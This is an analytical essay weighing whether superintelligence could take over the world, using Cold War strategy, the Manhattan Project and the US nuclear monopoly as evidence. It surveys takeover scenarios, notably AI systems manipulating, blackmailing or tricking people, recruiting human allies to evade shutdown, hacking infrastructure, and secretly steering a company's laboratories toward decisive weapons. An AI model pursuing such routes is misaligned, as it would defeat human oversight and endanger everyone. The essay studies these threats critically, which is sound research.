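# Can intelligence alone take over the world? The evidence of the Cold War

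## The question and its terms

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much a mind could achieve by thinking. Some think a mind far cleverer than any human could start with almost nothing and gain control of the world by persuading people to help it, earning money through trade, and inventing whatever weapons or machines it still lacked. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a version of this view. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, with 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. Amodei thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

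Others doubt that intelligence leads to power so readily, and one of their arguments comes from the Cold War. For more than four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union spent very large sums looking for ways to defeat each other. They hired many of their best scientists and strategists and tried some schemes that now sound absurd, but neither ever controlled the world. A 2026 essay on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, raises a more general doubt. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, yet people's working lives went on much as before. Smith considers whether intelligence has diminishing returns, since even a perfect reasoner can learn only so much from limited data, and tiny measurement errors soon ruin forecasts of chaotic systems. He thinks AI could bring large economic gains even if this hypothesis is true, because people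 can build more machines if they are willing to pay for them, and computers can handle enough data to pick up a factory's unwritten know-how, or perhaps to find regularities in nature too complex for a person to grasp.

Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "control of the world" and "intelligence", and on how strictly they take the claim that a mind could gain that control alone.

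### Takeover

Takeover means that an AI, a state or a small group of people gains lasting control over the world's main decisions against the will of those who held it, and no one can reverse this. The main decisions are the ones that bind everybody else, such as who may keep an army or build a dangerous technology.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three losses people could suffer in such an event. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. In disenfranchisement, humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement is closest to takeover as defined here, and it is easy to overlook because people can still live comfortably from day to day. When a state rather than an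 AI takes over, some humans keep their influence and all the others lose it.

A takeover can meet the condition "against the will" even if it begins voluntarily. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, describes a scenario in which companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems because the systems are good at the work. Sotala (2018), *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, counts this as a gradual takeover, although nobody has seized anything. Under the stricter definition, it becomes a takeover when people want the decisions back and cannot get them.

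An actor could cause a global catastrophe without taking over the world. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead that would let its holder cause such a catastrophe, defined as at least ten million deaths. Sotala notes that this doesn't require a superhuman mind, since whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war tomorrow. That person would probably control very little afterwards. At the extreme, however, harm and takeover overlap. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. An AI that killed everyone and kept running would certainly have taken over, whereas one that perished with its victims would not have.

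Winning one war also falls short of taking over the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. That coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about six weeks in early 1991 but then chose to stop, and Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years. To take over the world with that kind of superiority, the winner would have to defeat every serious opponent, including nuclear powers, and then keep all of them subdued.

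Being the strongest state is not enough either. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes this as an opportunity to set up an unchallengeable global government. But the United States did not control the world in those years, whether or not it could have. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, and communists won the civil war in China.

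### Intelligence, and intelligence alone

In this report, intelligence means the ability to predict, plan, invent and persuade. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses the word similarly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), for a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating and deducing. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields of thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term standard with his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

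The breadth of the definition matters because an argument that needs a broad definition can mistakenly rely on a narrow one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Bostrom's book makes this mistake by switching between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most things a human mind can do, a single measurable quantity rather like IQ, and skill at prediction and at fitting means to ends. A machine with only the third might be poor at conversation or chemistry. The criticism of the book is fair, but it doesn't apply to a definition that already includes invention and persuasion. Such a definition still leaves open whether a mind with all these abilities would thereby have power.

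The human record is ambiguous. People dominate other species, plausibly because of their intelligence. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a much larger growth in brains came before humans appeared and brought no comparable power. His review is quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's sixth chapter. Davis writes that a superintelligence might compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, or as an elephant does to a mouse. Carlsmith concedes that a single human without tools or education would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and that the actors that have really shaped the world are groups with technology, such as countries and companies. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could also form groups and use technology, but they would first need to obtain that technology.

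"Intelligence alone" means starting with thought and a channel of communication, but no army, territory, industry or large fortune. The word "alone" describes only the starting position, because any actor that ends up in control of the world must have acquired some of those things along the way. The dispute is over whether thought is enough to acquire them.

A mind with only a text channel can read messages and write replies, but it can act physically only through the people who read those replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity, do not think this is much of an obstacle. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them and simply asking them, and compares the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires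 from prison. But a crime boss enters prison with a gang, a reputation and money, so the comparison shows that someone can keep power in confinement, not that they can build it there. Two other examples on the site are more relevant. When OpenAI switched off its model GPT-4o, users protested in large numbers, though the model had done no more than flatter them, and another time a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. In both cases text moved strangers to act, but the strangers risked very little.

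The same mind could instead have a state's laboratories and army. Engineers would have orders to build its designs, generals would receive its plans, and it would not have to trick anyone. Amodei lists this as a separate danger, in which a dictator or a rogue company builds the country of geniuses and uses it to dominate everyone else. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) calls the corresponding school of thought the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first actor to build superintelligence and keep it under control will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority. A takeover by such a state would show how much intelligence adds to an army and an industrial base, but it would be little evidence of what a mind with neither could do. The Cold War superpowers had both and still failed to take over the world, which some people see as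 strong evidence that the mind with the text channel would fail too.

Most of the AI systems that worry people fall somewhere between these two cases. Amodei's geniuses have no bodies, but they have internet access, work at 10 to 100 times human speed and exist in millions of copies. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. But the copies would run in buildings owned by someone else, who could cut the power. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, and expects the copies to get round it by recruiting human allies to rent property and servers for them. An AI in that position starts with the use of industry that someone else owns, and the more easily the owner can take it back, the closer the AI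 is to having intelligence alone.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the six superpowers

A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's terms, is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Having one is different from taking over, because an actor could decline to use it. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. As the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today, and domination may require a position that no future attack could undo. An actor might also attempt a takeover without such an advantage. Sotala imagines several AI systems, each of which could win if it prepared for long enough but fears that another will strike first. A system might then gamble on a small chance of takeover, because waiting would make the chance even smaller.

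Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help a mind reach such a lead. According to the reading guide, a skill is a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so hacking better than any living hacker is not enough. The table lists each superpower, its use in a takeover, and the people or machines it would need.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | What it needs outside the mind |
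|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Raises all the other abilities | Computer hardware, electricity, new data |
| Strategy | Reaches distant goals and overcomes opponents | Nothing to make the plan; people or machines to carry it out |
| Social manipulation | Wins supporters, escapes control | People who listen and then act |
| Hacking | Steals money, computers and infrastructure | Connected machines with security flaws |
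| Technology research | Creates weapons and surveillance | Laboratories, materials, factories |
| Economic productivity | Earns money to pay for the rest | Customers, banks, someone to hold property |

Only strategy, then, can go on entirely inside a mind, and even a strategist needs information. Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) argues that a program can gain only so much by rewriting its own code. Benthall takes prediction as the core of intelligence and describes it with Bayes' rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D), which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once the data D are in. A reasoner can improve this calculation only until it is exact and runs as fast as the hardware allows. It cannot reason its way to a better starting estimate P(H), because that is whatever it believed before the data came. To improve further, it needs better data, which it can get only by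 interacting with the thing it wants to predict. The argument limits what a mind cut off from the world could gain by rewriting itself. But an AI with an internet connection is not cut off, and the argument does not establish how far below that limit human beings are.

Technology research depends most on other people's physical work. Smith's example is the German firm Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody can steal the method because it consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees, some of whom do not realise they know them. A factory would face the same difficulty in making a weapon, even from a perfect design. Smith adds that AI with enough sensors might pick up such knowledge quickly, but the sensors would have to be in the factory. Yudkowsky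 and Soares's site suggests a much shorter route, in which a superintelligence needs only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Amodei expects AI systems to take control of existing robots or build new ones, and remarks that people already do a great deal of work for others they have never met.

A mind might not need all six. The reading guide notes that one skill can produce others, as when a system good at AI research builds itself social skills. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that being far superior in one or two respects may be enough.

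### The Cold War in brief

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that followed the Second World War. Dialogue Review dates its start to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Historians more often choose 1947, when President Harry Truman promised American support to countries under communist pressure. The Cold War ended between 1989, when communist governments fell across eastern Europe, and December 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up.

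Each superpower led a bloc. The United States and its western European allies formed the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in 1949, and the Soviet Union bound most of eastern Europe to itself through the Warsaw Pact in 1955. Many countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America belonged to neither bloc, and the superpowers competed for them with aid, arms and secret operations. The war was "cold" because the two never fought each other openly on a large scale. They backed opposite sides in wars in Korea, from 1950 to 1953, and later in Vietnam and Afghanistan. They came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By then each could do terrible damage to the other, and both came to rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable harm in return.

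Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 to collect and analyse information about foreign states. The "intelligence" in its name has the older meaning of such information. From 1948 the CIA also had orders to carry out covert action, in which a state tries to change events abroad while hiding its part in them. The Soviet KGB, or Committee for State Security, took that name in 1954 and took over the work of a series of earlier secret police services. It had a much wider remit than the CIA. It spied abroad, hunted foreign spies at home, guarded the borders and suppressed dissent among Soviet citizens.

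The RAND Corporation began just after the Second World War as a research project for the American air force and became an independent non-profit organisation in California in 1948. It paid mathematicians, economists and physicists to think about war. Its staff and consultants included John von Neumann, a founder of game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. RAND produced studies but commanded no troops and ran no spies, so its work led to action only if it convinced a general or an official.

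## The argument from the Cold War, premise by premise

The Cold War superpowers had armies, factories and laboratories as well as clever people, and neither took over the world. Someone who doubts that intelligence alone could do it might argue as follows. The wording is a reconstruction and is not taken from any particular author.

1. Each superpower badly wanted to defeat the other.
2. Each put a great deal of first-rate thought into finding a way.
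3. The search was wide and included outlandish schemes, meaning state projects that rested on untested or bizarre ideas.
4. Nothing that either side found gave it control of the world.
5. An actor with intelligence alone would start with less than the superpowers had.

So a similar amount of thought would probably not be enough for such an actor to take over the world.

The conclusion applies only to a similar amount of thought, so it leaves open what a far more capable mind could do. It is also only probable. If one long search finds nothing, another of the same size is less likely to succeed. How much less likely depends on whether the first searchers were looking for the same thing, which is why premise 1 matters so much.

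### What the superpowers wanted

American officials set out their aims in secret papers, which are better evidence than their speeches. The best known is NSC 68, a report to the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy. A group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department finished it in April 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China. NSC 68 said that the Soviet Union "seeks to impose its absolute authority over the rest of the world". It set a smaller aim for the United States, which was to build up its own strength and that of its allies, reduce Soviet power, and in time encourage the Soviet system to change from within. It rejected attacking first, partly because many Americans would find that repugnant. It also described such an attack as unlikely to work, since atomic weapons alone would probably not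 make the Soviet leaders surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

NSC 68 is weak evidence of Soviet intentions, because Dean Acheson, the secretary of state at the time, later admitted that its purpose was to bludgeon the rest of the government into a decision. It is much stronger evidence of what American planners were prepared to propose to each other in private, and they did not propose to run the world.

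In the summer of 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower had three teams each spend several weeks building the best case for a different strategy toward the Soviet Union. The exercise was called Project Solarium, after a room in the White House. The diplomat George Kennan's team argued for containment, which meant patiently holding Soviet power where it was, mostly by political and economic means. Major General James McCormack's team wanted to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and threaten general war if Soviet forces crossed it. Vice Admiral Richard Conolly's team argued for rollback, a campaign of political, economic and covert pressure to break the bloc up. Eisenhower told them that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. The policy he approved that October kept containment and relied heavily on nuclear weapons. Its drafters saw no way to detach a major eastern European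 country from the bloc without war or Soviet consent. The following June, Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory if the whole area from the Elbe to Vladivostok lay in ruins, its people starving and without a government.

The Doolittle Report of 1954 is the most aggressive of these papers. Eisenhower had asked General James Doolittle to secretly examine the CIA's covert operations. Doolittle described the Soviet Union as "an implacable enemy whose avowed objective is world domination" and wrote that "there are no rules in such a game". He said Americans would have to learn to subvert and sabotage their enemies by cleverer methods than their enemies used, and might have to accept a philosophy he called repugnant. But the purpose he gave was American survival. He also recommended that the government set definite worldwide objectives and draw up a long-range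 plan for reaching them, which suggests that it still lacked an adequate plan nine years after the Second World War.

The historian Melvyn Leffler describes the American aim in less defensive terms in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992). He shows that officials such as Nitze wanted the United States to be clearly stronger than the Soviet Union, rather than in balance with it, and thought that anything less would lead to defeat. This was an ambition to lead the world, which other countries had reason to resent, but it fell well short of permanently taking the main decisions away from everyone else.

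Soviet aims are harder to establish. Communist doctrine held that socialism would eventually win everywhere, so a Soviet leader could sincerely believe in a communist world without planning to conquer it. Joseph Stalin was often cautious. He withdrew his troops from northern Iran in 1946 under pressure, and in 1948 he told Yugoslav communists that the communist uprising in Greece should end because the United States and Britain would never let it succeed. But in 1950 he approved North Korea's invasion of the South. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country from the mid-1950s, said that war between the two systems was not inevitable and expected socialism to win by outproducing capitalism.

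Historians who worked after the Soviet archives began to open disagree about Soviet motives. Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov, in *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War* (1996), describe a mixture of revolutionary faith and traditional imperial interest. John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Cold War* (2005), thinks Stalin wanted to dominate Europe as thoroughly as Hitler had, though without a timetable. Vojtech Mastny, in *The Cold War and Soviet Insecurity* (1996), mainly emphasizes fear, and describes Stalin's need for security as so great that nothing could have satisfied it. Mastny's view makes it hardest to separate security from takeover, because a state that can feel safe only when nobody can threaten it would need something close to control of the world. But none of these historians describes a working Soviet plan to gain such control.

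Premise 1 is therefore true if "defeat" means weakening the other side, winning over its allies and hoping for its collapse, but not if it means takeover. However, American leaders held back partly because their search had turned up no good way to do more. Nitze's group rejected an attack in part because they did not expect it to succeed, and Eisenhower rejected rollback in part because he saw no way to do it without unacceptable losses. If an adviser had found an easy and safe way to disarm the Soviet Union, either administration might have become more ambitious. So the absence of an attempt is some evidence that nobody had found a good method, though it is weaker evidence than a determined attempt that failed.

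### How much the failure can prove

For example, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that human-scale cleverness suffices, meaning that the best human thought, backed by a superpower's resources, can find a way to take over the world. A state is certain to fail if such cleverness does not suffice, and even if it does, the state might fail through bad luck, poor execution or a good move by its opponent.

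Imagine 200 possible histories, 100 in which cleverness suffices and 100 in which it does not. Suppose also that states that truly tried would still have failed 30% of the time. Then 30 of the first hundred histories end in failure, along with all of the second hundred. Someone who knows only that both superpowers failed is in one of those 130 histories, and in 30 of them cleverness suffices, which is about 23%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

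0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.23

Now suppose the superpowers hardly tried, so that failure was 90% likely even if cleverness suffices. Failure then occurs in 90 of the first hundred histories and all of the second hundred. Four decades of failure would therefore lower the belief only from 50% to 90 in 190, or about 47%.

The table adds a case halfway between these, and a second person who begins at 90%.

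| How hard the superpowers tried to take over | Chance of failure even if cleverness suffices | Belief after the failure, starting from 50% | Belief after the failure, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They truly tried | 30% | 23% | 73% |
| Halfway between | 60% | 38% | 84% |
| They hardly tried | 90% | 47% | 89% |

The percentages are invented, and only the pattern matters. Given what officials wrote in NSC 68 and Solarium, the middle row seems to show about the most the argument can support. The superpowers worked hard on things that might have led to takeover, such as breaking up the other's bloc, but made almost no effort at takeover itself. A person who began nearly sure that intelligence alone is enough would have little reason to change their mind.

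The two superpowers' failures were not independent. Each superpower was the main obstacle to the other, and both were limited by the science of the time. If the failures had been independent, with a 30% chance each, both would have occurred only 9% of the time, and the belief would have dropped from 50% to about 8%.

### The other four premises

Premise 2 is broadly right about the talent, and a later section estimates its size in genius-years. But much of that talent worked on how to avoid losing. One of RAND's most influential studies in the 1950s, led by Albert Wohlstetter, was about how to protect American bombers from a surprise attack. The quality of the talent was also uneven. Doolittle told Eisenhower that the CIA had grown into a sprawling organisation with some doubtful people, and in his report he asked for a smaller and better workforce. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA,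 left many of the recommendations undone and did not show the report to his senior aides. Large organisations can employ many clever people and still ignore good advice, so a headcount overstates how much intelligence the superpowers used.

The width of the search in premise 3 is easier to document on the American side. Both superpowers looked into psychic powers, but Reason's *Psychic Soldiers, Mind Readers, and Dolphin Drones* (2026) reports that few Soviet documents on the subject have come to light, so the Soviet evidence is mostly stories. In 2015 Nikolai Patrushev, then the secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that the former American secretary of state Madeleine Albright had thought Siberia did not belong to Russia. His source was a psychic trained by the KGB, who had supposedly read her mind from a photograph. Governments willing to study mind reading were not rejecting ideas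 for being too strange. But they might not have recognised a good strange idea, and some ideas would have needed technology that nobody yet had.

The historical record shows that premise 4 is true. The American nuclear monopoly is the hardest case for it, because some people think the United States found the means to control the world and chose not to use them.

Premise 5 holds only if an actor with intelligence alone would face the same opposition as the superpowers did. In that case it looks obvious, because the superpowers had everything such an actor lacks, thought a great deal, and still failed. But a superpower attracts an opponent of its own size, with spies and missiles aimed at it, whereas a newcomer with no army might go unwatched for some time. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, uses the Spanish conquest of Peru to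 argue that an actor that starts small can still win. It attributes Francisco Pizarro's victory, with a few hundred men, to his capture of the emperor Atahualpa during a civil war, after which the Incas' own chain of command worked for the invaders. Pizarro started with less than the Incas, but he had much more than intelligence. He brought soldiers, horses and steel, and European diseases had already weakened the population.

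### Related reasons for doubt

The Cold War argument rests on a track record and does not explain why so much thought failed to produce control. Other sceptics have proposed explanations, usually with AI in mind. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the most sweeping case, arguing that general AI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system a mind is. If so, the question of an AI takeover hardly arises. The Cold War argument does not depend on this claim, so someone who expects very capable machines can still accept it.

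A different explanation is that thinking has limits of its own. Edward Geist, a historian by training who now works at RAND, argues this from the early history of AI in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015), his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, a RAND researcher, wrote a program called the General Problem Solver and even tried to make it improve itself. Geist recounts that it could in principle solve any problem that its users specified completely, but it was bad at practical problems because these rarely come fully specified. By the 1970s, researchers had concluded that a program's power came more from the knowledge it contained than from the sophistication of its reasoning. In the 1980s they found that relying on knowledge had limits too, since in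 the worst case the time needed to answer even a simple question grew exponentially.

Geist's best example can support either side. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO entered a national war-game tournament in 1981, in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. Experienced players laughed at its odd collection of ships, and then lost to it. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a completely different fleet. So a machine did find an outlandish scheme that worked, but in a game with written rules that it could simulate repeatedly. Most of its ideas were useless, and Lenat had to weed out the bad lines of enquiry. He gave himself 60% of the credit.

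Parts of the review are now out of date. In 2015 Geist wrote that neural networks had yet to reason as the older programs did, but they have since proved new theorems. The result about exponential time still holds, but it describes the worst case, and a machine plotting a takeover could choose plans that avoid the hardest calculations. Geist points out that humans cope with such problems by using fallible rules of thumb. A machine might have better ones. Geist's other objection holds up better, because inventors need many failed attempts to get a technology working, and a cleverer inventor would still have to make some of them.

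According to the bookseller Kraina Książek, Geist argues in a later book that cheap fakery can make even the smartest agent behave stupidly and self-destructively. RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists a 2025 work, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which proposes a preliminary framework for identifying the fundamental limits on such machines. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives a physical reason for the limit on forecasting that Smith mentions. In a chaotic system, some of the uncertainty is at the scale of atoms, and no amount of intelligence can remove it. This rules out a takeover plan that depends on a long and exact forecast, but it is less of an obstacle to a planner who watches events and adjusts.

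In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus presents other people as the obstacle to carrying out a plan. He borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the many ways the world resists a plan. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned in secret with a few trusted men. Putin counted on his spies to supply information, line up collaborators and stir up unrest before the army arrived. But nobody around him could safely contradict him, so informants told spies what they wanted to hear, the spies did the same for senior officers, and the errors eventually reached Putin. An AI that can act only through people would depend on them at least as heavily as Putin did.

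Elkus also notes that researchers worry a great deal about machines misinterpreting what people want, but very little about people obstructing machines. People already do this. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trick the companies' software into raising fares, and much of the traffic that advertisers pay for online is fake. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American health authorities with enormous resources could not get the public to wear masks consistently. Elkus accepts that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. The health authorities also faced a harder task than many plotters would, since they wanted nearly everyone to comply and a plotter might need only a few hundred people. Still, this kind of resistance would explain part of the Cold War record, because American and Soviet planners also had to work through allies, informants and officials with interests of their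 own.

James Fodor, another critic of takeover scenarios, argues that Ajeya Cotra's, Yudkowsky's and Karnofsky's accounts of how an AI might win all pass too quickly over the intermediate steps of doing research, building weapons and gaining followers. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, Fodor writes, without any clear increase in the rate of progress, so more thinkers need not mean proportionally more discoveries. Weapons need factories, materials and long testing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production. Leaders such as Napoleon won loyalty partly through their presence and their victories, which an AI that appeared only on a screen would lack. An AI that used a human front man would depend on that person, and one that relied on money would risk a government freezing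 its accounts.

Fodor's list makes premise 5 more specific. The superpowers already had the factories, test ranges and loyal officers, while an actor with intelligence alone would have to obtain them and hide what they were for. Fodor does not think these obstacles are necessarily insurmountable. One reader replied that a society of AI systems would think and communicate much faster than human scientists, so it might need far less time to accumulate ideas that took people decades. Faster thinking would not by itself speed up a test flight or a laboratory culture.

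The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that the plotter would make mistakes. All complex software has bugs, and developers mainly fix the ones that affect its intended use. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, which did not harm his chess, and titotal expects an AI to have similar blind spots outside its own field. Nobody can train it on past examples of running a secret global conspiracy, so it would have to improvise some steps and get them right the first time. The superpowers had the same problem, since Kennan's and Conolly's teams could write strategies but could not practise the Cold War and start again.

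Titotal therefore predicts that people will see failed takeover attempts first and strengthen their defences after each one, because an AI would need far more ability to succeed than to try. An AI might strike early for fear of a stronger rival, as Sotala also suggests. Critics answered that a capable AI would know which skills it lacked and avoid plans that relied on them, or wait until it had improved. They also pointed out that companies will deliberately train AI to plan, persuade and run large organisations, which are some of the skills a takeover requires. Progress could also be fast, as in Go, where programs went from beating good players to beating the best within months. Titotal replied that taking over the world is more like driving, where rare events held machines back long after they could handle an ordinary road.

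Titotal describes one route that seems less far-fetched than the rest. An AI could gain wealth and influence through a company or small country that believes it controls the AI, and use that company's or country's laboratories to develop a decisive weapon. Titotal still expects an early AI to fail at this, because the plan has many steps and depends on many unpredictable people. But an AI that got that far would have wealth, influence and laboratories as well as intelligence, and its position would begin to resemble that of a Cold War state.

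## The atomic bomb and the American monopoly

A few physicists' calculations led within seven years to the atomic bomb, which could destroy a city. This is one of the clearest examples in history of thought becoming power. But the United States had to build enormous factories to turn the calculations into a weapon, and even its monopoly on the bomb did not give it control of the world.

### From fission to a bomb

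In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons hit them. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated how much energy this released, and Frisch named the process fission. Few experts had expected fission. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had called hopes of harnessing the atom "moonshine", according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history (Gosling, 2010). Enrico Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without realising it.

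Fission also releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each split atom splits two others, 80 rounds of doubling split about 2⁸⁰ atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. A fast chain reaction does this in about a millionth of a second. The difficulty was obtaining the material. Only uranium-235 looked suitable, and it makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. With the methods of 1940, a single laboratory instrument would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram.

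Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Britain, did the theoretical work that made a bomb look practical. A British committee code-named MAUD built on their work. Its report of July 1941 estimated that ten kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Gosling credits this report with turning the American effort around. Meanwhile, Glenn Seaborg in California had identified plutonium, which a reactor could make from the common kind of uranium. The American programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project, built plants to produce both materials. It tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and in August the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a uranium bomb and Nagasaki with a plutonium one.

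The table shows where the money went up to the end of 1945, using figures from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Part of the project | Cost (millions of 1945 dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (separating uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (making plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (designing the bombs) | 74 | 4% |
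| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, according to his *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). At most a couple of thousand of them were at Los Alamos, the part most people remember because Robert Oppenheimer and the other famous physicists worked there. Turnover was so high that about half a million people worked on the project before it produced a bomb. The scientists badly underestimated the effort required. In November 1941 a committee told the government that separating enough uranium would cost between $50 million and $100 million, but the plants at Oak Ridge that did this cost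 more than ten times the higher figure. The B-29, the aircraft that carried the bomb, cost even more, at about $3 billion according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

### The ideas without the factories

Other countries had many of the same ideas but no bomb in 1945. German physicists made several mistakes, but Wellerstein thinks these mattered much less than Germany's failure to start industrial production. The German government decided against a large programme in June 1942 because it expected the work to take three or four years and needed the labour and materials for other weapons. Britain had the best plan in the world in the MAUD report, but it could not spare the resources to build the plants while fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to join the Americans. The Soviet Union obtained much of the American design through espionage but did not test a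 bomb until August 1949, and Wellerstein has seen estimates that the work took about 600,000 people.

In *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, Teller recalls that Niels Bohr, who had helped to explain fission, warned a group of physicists in about 1939 that nobody could get the material for a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. When Bohr later saw the project, he told Teller that the Americans had done just that. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

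The scientists did not own the factories they needed, so they had to get them by persuasion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee without a permanent job, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb, and an adviser read the president a summary that October. The government spent only $6,000 on the research in February 1940, but by August 1944 the project was spending $111 million a month. This is one of the closest historical parallels to a mind that can act only by sending messages, but Szilard relied on Einstein's fame, the war had made the government willing to listen, and the MAUD report had given it a definite plan to pay for.

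Szilard also had no control over how the government used the bomb, though he and other scientists had persuaded it to build the most powerful weapon in the world. In July 1945 he and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking the United States not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused an offer of surrender terms. The petition had no effect on the government's decision.

### What the monopoly consisted of

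After the war the project shrank, and for some time the United States had very few bombs. The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Scott Gartner gives higher numbers in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The two counts may include different things, since many early weapons existed only as separate parts.

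| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total explosive power (millions of tons of TNT) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The entire American stockpile in 1949 had less than a tenth of the explosive power of a single bomb that the Soviet Union tested in October 1961.

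Very few Americans knew how many atomic bombs the country had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, who asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. President Truman did not learn the size of the stockpile until 1947. A witness recalled that he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Planners thought that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. In April 1947 there were probably enough parts for seven, and none was fully assembled. The armed forces did not have enough trained teams to assemble even those few.

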